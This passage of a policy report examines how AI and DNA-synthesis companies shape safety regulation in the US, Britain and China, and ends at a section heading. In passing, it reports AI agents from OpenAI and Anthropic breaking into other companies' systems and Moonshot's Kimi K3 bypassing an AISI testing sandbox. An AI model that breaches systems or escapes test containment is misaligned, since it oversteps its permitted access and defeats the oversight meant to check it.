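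The fourth change went against developers by removing their protection from lawsuits, the most valuable thing the bill offered them. Consumer lawyers and civil society groups had attacked this protection. The lawyers had argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, and the final wording comes close to that position. The industry groups had opposed the bill even with the protection in it, so its removal was not simply a trade between the two sides.

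A January 2026 version of California's SB 813 would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission (California Senate Rules Committee, 2026). Amendments of 24 August removed the commission and the state's duty to develop both minimum and more advanced safety standards. The next day, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, wrote to the bill's author to welcome the removal and a clause clarifying that no developer needs an audit to operate in California.

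This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since the text moved toward what an industry group wanted. It does not show that the group caused the change or that the change harmed the public. The Business Software Alliance argued that methods for auditing AI were too immature for the state to favour any of them, and GovAI's findings on biological safeguards support that argument. But a commission could have helped develop such methods, and California has given up that opportunity.

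The group still opposed the bill, partly because companies might feel forced to buy audits to protect themselves from lawsuits. It wanted the law to state that a court could not treat the lack of an audit as proof of fault. Under the final text, failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, but there is no similar protection for a company that declines an audit.

For biosecurity, the removal of the list of risks may matter more than any of this, though it attracted less attention. Under the early text, a certifier had to explain how it would handle biological threats. Under the final text, a company could buy a reputable audit that doesn't cover them. The removal may be innocent, since the law no longer has anyone certify that a model is safe. The agency's working groups could restore biological risk when they choose standards, but they would need a biosecurity expert among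 their members to do it well.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, requires anyone who carries out audits connected with state law to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must also keep their reports for ten years. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that industry could not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

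Neither law requires a developer to submit to an outside audit, however. California now regulates auditors but does not generally require developers to hire them. Under SB 813, an auditor may accept a fee from the company it assesses, provided the fee does not depend on the result. This condition stops a company from paying for a favorable result directly, but the auditor still has an incentive to please a paying client, as credit rating agencies did.

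Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its support for both measures on the day Newsom signed them. The Business Software Alliance lists OpenAI among its 44 members, so for at least a short time OpenAI's own association was campaigning against a bill that OpenAI endorsed. One member does not control an association of that size, but a legislator who had heard from both could reasonably have asked which of them represented OpenAI's position.

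Stricter rules may follow. On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to carry out the two laws faster, with the main steps due in 2027. He also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on placing independent verifiers inside frontier developers and on a government-verified "kill switch" for their models. On-site verifiers would see much of the evidence companies can now keep private, including tests they considered and dropped.

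### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was similarly weakened. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology trade groups opposed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's 2025 law, SB 53. That law requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who disclose dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke well of New York's amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

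The deleted ban would have let the state decide that a model was too dangerous to release, whereas a transparency law leaves that decision to the developer and requires the developer to explain it. The companies' approval of the amended Act is therefore weak evidence about whether they would accept a rule that lets the state block a release, which is the kind of rule that would matter most if a model could help someone start a pandemic.

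Illinois has gone further than either state on audits. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, while California only regulates the auditors. SB 315 will be a better test of the companies' intentions than SB 813, because supporting optional audits commits a developer to nothing. A developer that defends compulsory audits accepts an expense and gives up some control over what outsiders learn.

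### One national rule or many state rules

Most large AI companies say they want a single national law, but they disagree about how strict it should be and what should happen to state laws. Under full pre-emption, a federal law would replace the state laws on its subject. Under "floor" pre-emption, it would replace only the weaker ones, so states could still demand more.

OpenAI and Anthropic started from different positions on state AI laws. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for relief from these laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. When Congress then considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the *New York Times*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

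OpenAI has since changed its position. In a 9 September 2026 post backing California's bills, it urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, which would apply to models based on what they can do. Newsom had vetoed a broader California bill in 2024 partly because it relied on a model's size instead.

In December 2025, without waiting for Congress, Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026), the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when third parties use their products unlawfully. If Congress agreed, a state might be unable to penalise the developer of a model used to make a pathogen under a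 law written for such cases. General laws, such as those on consumer protection, would still apply.

The AI developer xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, as did the Justice Department. Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026 with a narrower law based on giving notice, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have led Colorado to act sooner, but the order of events does not prove it.

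The main proposal in Congress is a June 2026 draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the exchange it offered companies. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI systems. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and the most powerful models would have to publish safety plans and, every six months, hire licensed auditors with full access to their records, staff and systems. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The severe risks covered by the draft included a model helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction.

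The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. This threshold probably excludes most biological models. The bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline that replaced this bar with floor pre-emption, which sets a federal minimum and lets states impose stricter rules.

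Her position has grown stronger because Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build their successors.

This is unwelcome to companies that wanted pre-emption above all. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December that pre-emption was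 not an aim in itself and that companies needed one consistent standard. He said conflicting state rules burden small businesses most.

That may well be true of rules on children's privacy or chatbots, but it is a poor argument about frontier safety, where the federal proposals exempt small businesses anyway. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah on the same panel, objected to the three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. A pandemic is one of the clearest examples of such a risk, so the case for a national rule is stronger for biosecurity than for most of what the states regulate. But Congress would have to actually pass one. If it blocked state laws first and then failed to agree on a replacement,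 nobody would be setting safety rules for developers.

### Money for both sides

Companies and their executives have backed these positions with money. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees that has more than $100 million in backing and favours a light national framework over state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

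These sums are far larger than what the two companies had spent on registered lobbyists. In federal filings for 2024, OpenAI reported $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, though both probably spend more now. A lobbyist has to persuade an official, while a large campaign fund can make a legislator hesitate to introduce a bill at all. Comparing early and final texts would not reveal that effect.

Brockman signed the Accord for a company that now asks for mandatory regulation, and he also helped to fund a campaign against the sponsor of a state safety law. The donations were his own, and a person can consistently want strict federal rules and no state ones. But a government that wants to know a company's position on regulation should look at its executives' donations as well as its blog posts.

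### Why would a company ask for regulation?

The generous explanation for OpenAI's call is that a law would also bind its rivals, which a voluntary pledge such as the Accord cannot do. The federal proposals fit this explanation reasonably well, because they would bind the largest developers, who compete with one another. They would also spare small firms, which makes them a poor way to keep newcomers out.

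The less generous account is that the companies expect regulation whatever they do and are choosing the version that suits them. Publishing a safety framework takes little work if a company already has one, and many developers already have the internal safety teams that the Accord calls for. A national law could also override stricter state laws. The timing also fits. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, so by September stricter rules looked likely with or without their support.

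A company can have both motives, but evidence of which is stronger would help a government decide how much weight to give the company's advice.

The first thing to look for is whether a company supports a duty that would change what it does. Illinois's compulsory audits would qualify, as would a rule that let officials stop a release. Endorsing SB 813 reveals very little, because the bill doesn't require developers to do anything.

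A company's position on pre-emption is a sharper test of whether it wants consistent rules or weaker ones. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggests that Congress find the strongest protections in state law and match them in a national one. A company concerned mainly about inconsistency should accept that, because it and its rivals would then face one rulebook, while a company that wanted weaker rules would find a reason to refuse. Opposition to floor pre-emption alone is harder to interpret, because a federal floor would still let fifty states add their own requirements.

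Private papers would also help, as the confidential lobbying papers on the EU's Code did. Congress could openly ask for similar papers when Trahan's bill reaches a committee. Members could ask each developer for the amendments that it, or a trade association on its behalf, has proposed, and publish them next to the company's statements in favour of regulation.

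## How do Britain and China bring companies in?

Neither Britain nor China has passed a general law on AI, but both governments work closely with the companies that build it. Britain asks developers for access to their models and, since October 2026, has also asked them for help with biological defence. In China, companies help write technical standards under the direction of state bodies.

### British access by agreement

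The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, several developers agreed to let the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, test models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The government has since signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

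In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) from DSIT, the government's science and technology department, Google DeepMind promises AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, joint research and more exchange of technical information. The memorandum runs for 36 months, is not legally binding, and does not specify which versions of a model AISI will see, how long before release, or what AISI may publish. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is looser still, since the two sides agree only that their work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

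In practice, AISI has obtained more than these texts guarantee. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it tools that are not public and details of their safeguards. A tester who knows how a filter works can look for its weak points directly. AISI also helps the companies fix the weaknesses it finds, which gives them a reason to cooperate without a legal duty.

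But the memoranda do not let AISI demand anything, including records of abandoned tests or suspicious users. A developer could stop cooperating, or hand over a model too late for the findings to affect its release. AISI depends less on permission when a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone can then download and test the model. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed an AISI testing sandbox in August 2026.

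The Google DeepMind memorandum covers much more than security. British scientists get priority access to AlphaGenome, a model for studying DNA, but the promise to AISI mentions only "frontier models", so it may not cover biological ones. Google DeepMind will also support automated laboratories and try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's school curriculum. A government that wants all this from a company may hesitate to impose a rule the company dislikes. The memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company's bids for public contracts, but it contains no similar assurance about regulation.

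### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use frontier AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists what each partner will contribute:

| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| British government | £100 million in funding |
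| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration; it "will look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and specialised science models |
| Basecamp Research, a British AI and life sciences company | Access to its biological AI models, and technical expertise |

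The Lab does research and will not write rules for developers. Its first projects do not include judging whether its sponsors' models are safe to release. AISI does that kind of testing. The government gave AISI another £120 million in the same package, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), which mistakenly gives the sums in euros.

The Lab's research is not entirely separate from rule-making, however. The Lab will also work with Britain's medicines regulator to "inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines". Anthropic, a sponsor of the Lab, told the Hindustan Times that it wants AI involved in every stage of drug development, so the Lab could end up advising on rules that affect Anthropic's business. The Lab's staff would also be natural advisers on biosecurity rules for AI models.

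The sponsors' support could make that advice less independent. Two companies that a frontier AI law would probably cover are providing up to two-thirds of the £300 million, largely as credits for their own products. A company sets the price of its own credits, so £100 million in credits may cost it far less to provide. The Lab could also build its methods around particular models and then need the companies to renew its access. Its researchers might then avoid criticising a sponsor even if nobody asked them to.

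The government has so far answered that the Lab will be an "independent, non-profit organisation" with a scientific advisory committee drawn from academia, industry and the third sector. It also intends to seek philanthropic money. But in the announcement, the government explains the Lab's autonomy mainly as a way to move as fast as a frontier company, which concerns independence from the civil service more than from the Lab's suppliers. The Cabinet Office promised more details about the committee later. It did not explain how the Lab would handle conflicts of interest, or whether a sponsor's employees could sit on the committee.

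The Lab still has reasonable grounds for accepting the companies' help. It cannot study what frontier models can do for biological defence without using them, and paying full price would take money from the rest of its research. Having two rival suppliers also makes it less dependent on either. These grounds justify the help for research purposes, but they give officials no reason to treat the Lab's views on developers' duties as disinterested.

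Personal ties also connect the government to the sponsors. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the Lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. A register of interests that covered only the Lab's staff would miss such connections, though this one does not show that anyone acted improperly.

### The law Britain has not passed

In 2022 the British government chose to have existing regulators oversee the uses of AI rather than regulate the technology itself. Labour promised to go further when it won the 2024 election. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a commitment to legislate on the risks of the most powerful systems, which the government had not fulfilled by mid-2025. According to Reid, the October 2026 package consisted of money and institutions, with no bill. Britain has issued guidance for sellers of synthetic DNA, but it has no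 law that makes frontier developers test their models for biological misuse.

Ritchie and his co-authors recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, along with defensive measures against the risks of biological design tools. Such a regulator could have a legal right to the access that AISI now gets by agreement.

Developers might share less with AISI if its findings could lead to penalties. At present, a company can show AISI a weak safeguard and get help fixing it. But companies are least reliably open just before a lucrative launch, when AISI would most need a legal right to see test results. A law could preserve some of this openness by letting companies that promptly report faults correct them without penalty.

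For now, companies in Britain mostly supply evidence and resources, without the compulsory disclosure that some opponents of a formal company role would prefer.

### How Chinese companies join the drafting

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and AI. It oversees TC260, a committee that writes technical standards for cybersecurity and AI. Since 2024, TC260 has published a yearly AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks and suggests a response to each. The Framework is not binding, but standards and regulations may follow from it.

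TC260 organised specialist bodies, research institutes and companies to write its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the CAC's guidance, according to the preface. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, counts 26 participating organisations. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two state bodies among the participants but no company. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the acknowledgements in version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei.

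Companies probably have more to gain from the standards that follow. In January 2025, four months after the first Framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 in September 2025, the committee openly invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

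The grading system is based on how intelligent an AI model is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A biological model with a few hundred expert users would rank low on breadth of use, however dangerous its output. A drafting group without a biologist could easily overlook this.

State and research institutions lead China's work on AI safety standards. In March 2026 the standards committee TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab. The group's four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a think tank under the industry ministry, a research institute of the police ministry and a state evaluation centre. None comes from a commercial developer. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists TC260's six priorities for 2026, which include AI agents, guardrails and data security but not biological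 misuse.

Companies have more control over a standard's text when drafting starts in an industry association. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance says an association can bring together users and security firms to write a group standard, which can lead to industry and national standards. Security firms may sell the products that such standards require.

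Companies in China also take part through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which the industry ministry guides. In 2019 and 2020, its working groups made recommendations and wrote a joint industry pledge. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), these became the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Officials from a ministry think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), led the groups, so the pledge was partly the state's work.

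Leading companies can also reach top officials directly. Chinese Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report.

### What the Chinese texts say about biological misuse

According to China Daily, Version 2.0 of the Framework warns that extremists or terrorists could use AI to acquire weapons knowledge and even to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 notes that developers train models on broad data that may include the basics of such weapons, and that some systems can also look up documents while answering.

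One remedy it proposes is to exclude sensitive data about these weapons from training. This would do little to stop a system from finding the same information in a document later. The remedy also sets no capability threshold, so a developer could remove the listed data and release the model without checking what it could still help someone do. Excluding data on dangerous viruses could also make a biological model less useful for designing vaccines.

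Version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, gives more attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Its preface warns of automated cyberattacks and self-improving models but does not mention biology. That same month, however, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the CAC had flagged risks from combining AI with biology.

The companies' own promises are vaguer. In December 2024, 17 firms, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose their models' limits and research frontier risks. The commitments do not mention biological misuse or weapons of any kind, and they mention healthcare only as one of several fields in which companies should test how safe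 and reliable their models are. The signatories are AI, internet, security and telecoms companies, and none is a biotechnology firm.

Singer compares these promises with those that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul earlier in 2024. Only one of the 16 was Chinese. The Seoul signatories agreed to identify red lines for severe risks and plan what they would do if a model crossed one, but the signatories of the Chinese promises agreed to set "realistic" risk baselines, which lets each company decide what is realistic. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to encourage AI.

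An expanded version in July 2025 added a promise to assess and prevent the abuse of AI in high-risk situations, again without naming biology. In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate commitments on AI agents. CAICT updated its safety benchmark that month to include misuse in dangerous domains, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the updated benchmark.

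China has dealt with biological risks more fully elsewhere, including in the Tianjin Guidelines. Biosecurity specialists drafted those guidelines, not the bodies that write AI standards. A government with a similar division would need to bring the two groups together, because neither has all the expertise needed to write rules on biological AI models.

### What outsiders cannot see

An acknowledgement in the Framework shows that Alibaba took part, but not what the company asked for or whether it got what it wanted. In Brussels, critics could compare successive drafts with confidential lobbying papers. Anyone applying Carpenter and Moss's test for capture to the Chinese Framework would have little beyond its yearly editions and the list of contributors. Officials could also be the ones with influence, writing a text that companies then put their names to.

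Test results are hard to use for similar reasons. Companies can register for CAICT's assessments, but CAICT has historically published the results without naming the models, so a buyer or foreign government cannot tell whose safeguards failed. Under Framework 3.0, companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks. When the framework came out, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, acknowledged that China still lacked regular professional testing of safety guardrails.

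China also has a rough counterpart to AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions and that its influence at home was uncertain.

### Starting, writing and declining

| Question | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process? | The government, by negotiating with individual companies | The CAC, through TC260; the AIIA, under the industry ministry, for company pledges |
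| Who holds the pen? | Officials and the company agree each memorandum; there is no published frontier bill to draft | State-led committees, with companies among the contributors; industry bodies write some early standards and pledges |
| What happens to a company that declines? | The law does not penalise it, and AISI may lose access to its model | It can stay out of the drafting, but must obey any mandatory standard that results |

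The last row matters most for a company deciding whether to cooperate. A developer that refuses to work with Britain's AISI may lose some goodwill and free expert testing, but it can still release its model. In China, neither the Framework nor the December 2024 commitments carry a stated penalty for staying out. But Singer notes that Chinese industry has closer ties to government than Western industry, and that its initiatives usually follow official priorities. A large company might therefore find it hard to refuse, though outsiders would probably never learn of any pressure.

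China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Developers will have to follow it whether or not they help write it, so taking part in the drafting is the only way to influence the details. This gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to take part than British companies have. The difference is smaller for biological misuse, because TC260's announced priorities for 2026 do not include a mandatory standard on that subject.

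## What does biotechnology's own history of rule-making show?

Biotechnology has had safety rules for about fifty years, and scientists and companies helped write many of them. In the 1970s, biologists drew up the rules for recombinant DNA, and private firms later followed them although federal law did not require it. Since 2006, companies that sell synthetic DNA have written their own screening rules, and some of the largest now want Congress to require screening.

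### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA guidelines

The recombinant DNA technique combines genetic material from different sources, for example by putting a human gene into a bacterium. In the early 1970s some of the biologists developing the technique worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments, and they largely did.

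About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how research using recombinant DNA could resume. Most were molecular biologists, and many of them wanted to use the technique themselves. A few lawyers spoke and some journalists attended, but hardly anyone represented laboratory workers, people who lived near the laboratories or the wider public. Companies played little part because the industry barely existed. Genentech, one of its first firms, started in 1976.

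The participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Some experiments, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, would have to wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines. These also call for a biosafety committee at each research institution (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

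An institution that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH funding, but that penalty did not apply to companies that took no NIH money. Members of Congress proposed several bills to extend the rules to everyone, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them.

Companies mostly followed the guidelines anyway. A firm that ignored them would have strengthened the case for a law and been in a weak position in court after an accident. Some local governments also made the guidelines compulsory. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, did so in 1977 for every laboratory in the city, including private ones.

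The companies' objections were largely practical. They feared for their trade secrets, and the guidelines restricted cultures larger than ten litres, although making a drug requires far more than that. In 1980 the NIH set up a voluntary scheme that let firms submit their plans for confidential review. The NIH could also approve larger volumes, as it did for Eli Lilly's production of human insulin in bacteria.

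So rules for funded researchers can spread to private firms, but the conditions in this case were unusually favourable. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, as scientists concluded that most of the experiments were less dangerous than they had feared, and compliance became cheaper. Developers of frontier models may instead need stricter safeguards as their models become more capable.

Later critics objected more to what Asilomar left out than to its guidelines. The organisers had excluded biological weapons and human genetic alteration, and the meeting did not discuss who would own the technology. The historian Susan Wright argued that these omissions turned a political question into a technical one about containment, which only biologists seemed qualified to answer. Berg later defended the exclusions, saying that time was short and such uses were still speculative.

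Berg's defence is reasonable for a meeting of a few days, but the guidelines that followed kept the same narrow focus for years. The scientists who narrowed the agenda at Asilomar had little commercial interest. They did so partly because they discussed the risks they understood best and wanted to get back to work. Companies usually get the blame for narrow agendas, but a government that replaced company experts with academic ones could have the same problem.

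### From a smallpox fragment to a common protocol

The risk of deliberate misuse became hard to ignore in 2002, when researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made a working poliovirus without starting from a live virus. They used the published sequence and short pieces of synthetic DNA that companies sold.

In 2004 Congress made it a crime to produce the smallpox virus without permission. The law covered any virus with more than 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. Epstein and colleagues recount that DNA sellers worried they might help commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. Legislators could probably have avoided this by showing the draft to a few sellers.

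Two years later a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and ordered a 78-letter fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. The full genome has about 185,000 letters. The reporter found that many sellers screened orders only sometimes or not at all. That summer seven firms formed a consortium to agree on common practices and lobby for sensible regulation before anyone came to harm. The consortium worked with the FBI to establish how to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

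In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended compulsory screening standards and a requirement that federally funded researchers buy only from sellers that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because they could revise it easily and would not have to set up a regulator. The first rule to put such a condition on federal funding came 18 years after the board's recommendation.

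Meanwhile the companies argued over how much screening was enough. A group of German firms drafted a code under which a human expert would examine the closest match for each order. In July 2009 two of the largest sellers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, announced a faster and cheaper method that would automatically check orders against a fixed list of dangerous sequences, without an expert. Critics said it was less effective than what many firms already did, and by September the two companies had withdrawn it.

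In November, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined three other firms to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its protocol required an expert to review any order that might involve a pathogen or toxin. Critics had defeated the cheaper standard without a regulator, partly because two big companies had announced that standard publicly. A small seller that quietly skipped the expert review would not have attracted the same attention.

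### How screening works, and what it costs

A seller checks both the customer and the order. Under the 2009 protocol, customers gave their institution and contact details, and the seller checked their names against government watch lists. Anyone who ordered a sequence from a regulated pathogen also had to explain what it was for.

Software checks the order by comparing its DNA sequence with databases of known genes. Different DNA sequences can produce the same protein, so the software also translates the order into the proteins it could make. A cell reads DNA three letters at a time, so each of the two strands has three possible starting points, which gives six possible translations. If an order resembles something dangerous, an expert decides whether to accept it, question the customer further or refuse it.

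Harmless orders can also trigger a match, and the expert's time is expensive. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen steeply while the cost of skilled staff has not, so screening takes up a growing share of a seller's costs. Suppose a company makes $30 on an order, and an expert costing $60 an hour spends an hour on a false alarm. The company loses $30 on the order, while a rival that doesn't screen makes the full $30 and delivers sooner.

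Free tools now do much of the matching. One comes from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which endorsed INHR's recommendations. These tools help small sellers, but someone still has to investigate the customers whose orders they flag.

Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away revenue. He adds that providers who skip it "may win the order", and he therefore wants a national rule with audits and penalties.

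His position resembles that of the two AI developers who would each test for a month if the other did too. It also fits a less flattering pattern, in which companies ask the law to require what they already do. A screening mandate would cost Ansa little, since it already screens, and would raise costs for its less careful rivals. In this case the public would also gain, because a dangerous customer needs only one seller that doesn't screen.

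Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that screening rules could entrench large sellers, which find compliance easier. They recommend public technical standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small firms can buy screening instead of building their own systems. That would reduce the problem but also create another industry with an interest in strict rules.

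### Guidance, funding rules and their limits

The American government published its draft guidance eight days after the consortium announced its protocol in November 2009, and the consortium called the two largely consistent. Officials said they developed the final 2010 version "in the context of" existing industry protocols, but some people in the industry thought it set a lower standard than companies already met. The guidance covered only double-stranded DNA, the usual form of a full gene, and the screening it described was meant to detect dangerous stretches at least 200 letters long.

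When officials asked for comments in 2020, respondents broadly agreed that sellers should look for stretches as short as 40 to 50 letters. They also wanted the government to supply a database of dangerous sequences. The 2023 guidance reduced the length to 50 and extended the advice to RNA, single-stranded DNA and makers of benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory. It left the database largely to industry and other volunteers. On this evidence, American policy moved slowly more because of the government than because of resistance from the companies that took part.

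The table shows how the rules have changed since the consortium's protocol.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium protocol, 2009 | Member companies, by their own promise | Mainly the companies themselves |
| US guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Nobody | Nobody |
| US framework, 2024 | Federally funded researchers, when they buy | Sellers vouch for themselves |
| British guidance, October 2024 | Nobody | Nobody |
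| US policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, when they buy | A federal agency tests screening tools and sellers |
| Senate bill, not yet law | Sellers of DNA and synthesis machines to customers in the United States | Auditors, with surprise tests |

The 2024 framework at last tied federal research money to screening. Its draft covered every sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin. After feedback from interested parties, the White House limited the final text to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The narrower rule spares sellers many false alarms, but it relies on incomplete knowledge of which genes are dangerous. Calling the change regulatory capture would require knowing who asked for it and how many dangerous orders the wider rule would have caught.

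President Trump withdrew the order behind the framework in January 2025, before federal agencies had produced the technical standards and tests it called for. In May he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He also wanted to extend screening to research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

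The replacement was 15 months late. Meanwhile, the old framework's stricter second stage was due on 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had still not appeared. Companies that had planned for the second stage then received a different policy on 5 November.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes several ways in which the new policy is stronger. Funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of at least 50 letters with a tool verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also test the tools and suppliers by attacking them as a criminal might. New benchtop machines must generally refuse any job that a verified tool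 has not authorised. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

But the policy still applies only to people who take federal money, and NIST's work under it depends on available funds. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays the reactions of three specialists consulted by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could still order short fragments from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that there are other ways to alter DNA.

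Under Britain's guidance, sellers should verify every customer's identity and have customers update their details every 18 months. Buyers should say when an order contains a sequence of concern, and both sides should keep records of such orders for at least three years. Mehta and Hopkins note that the guidance has no enforcement mechanism comparable to the American funding rule, so a British seller that follows it can lose business to one that doesn't. The European Union is considering a law that would require all sellers to screen, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue.

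### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

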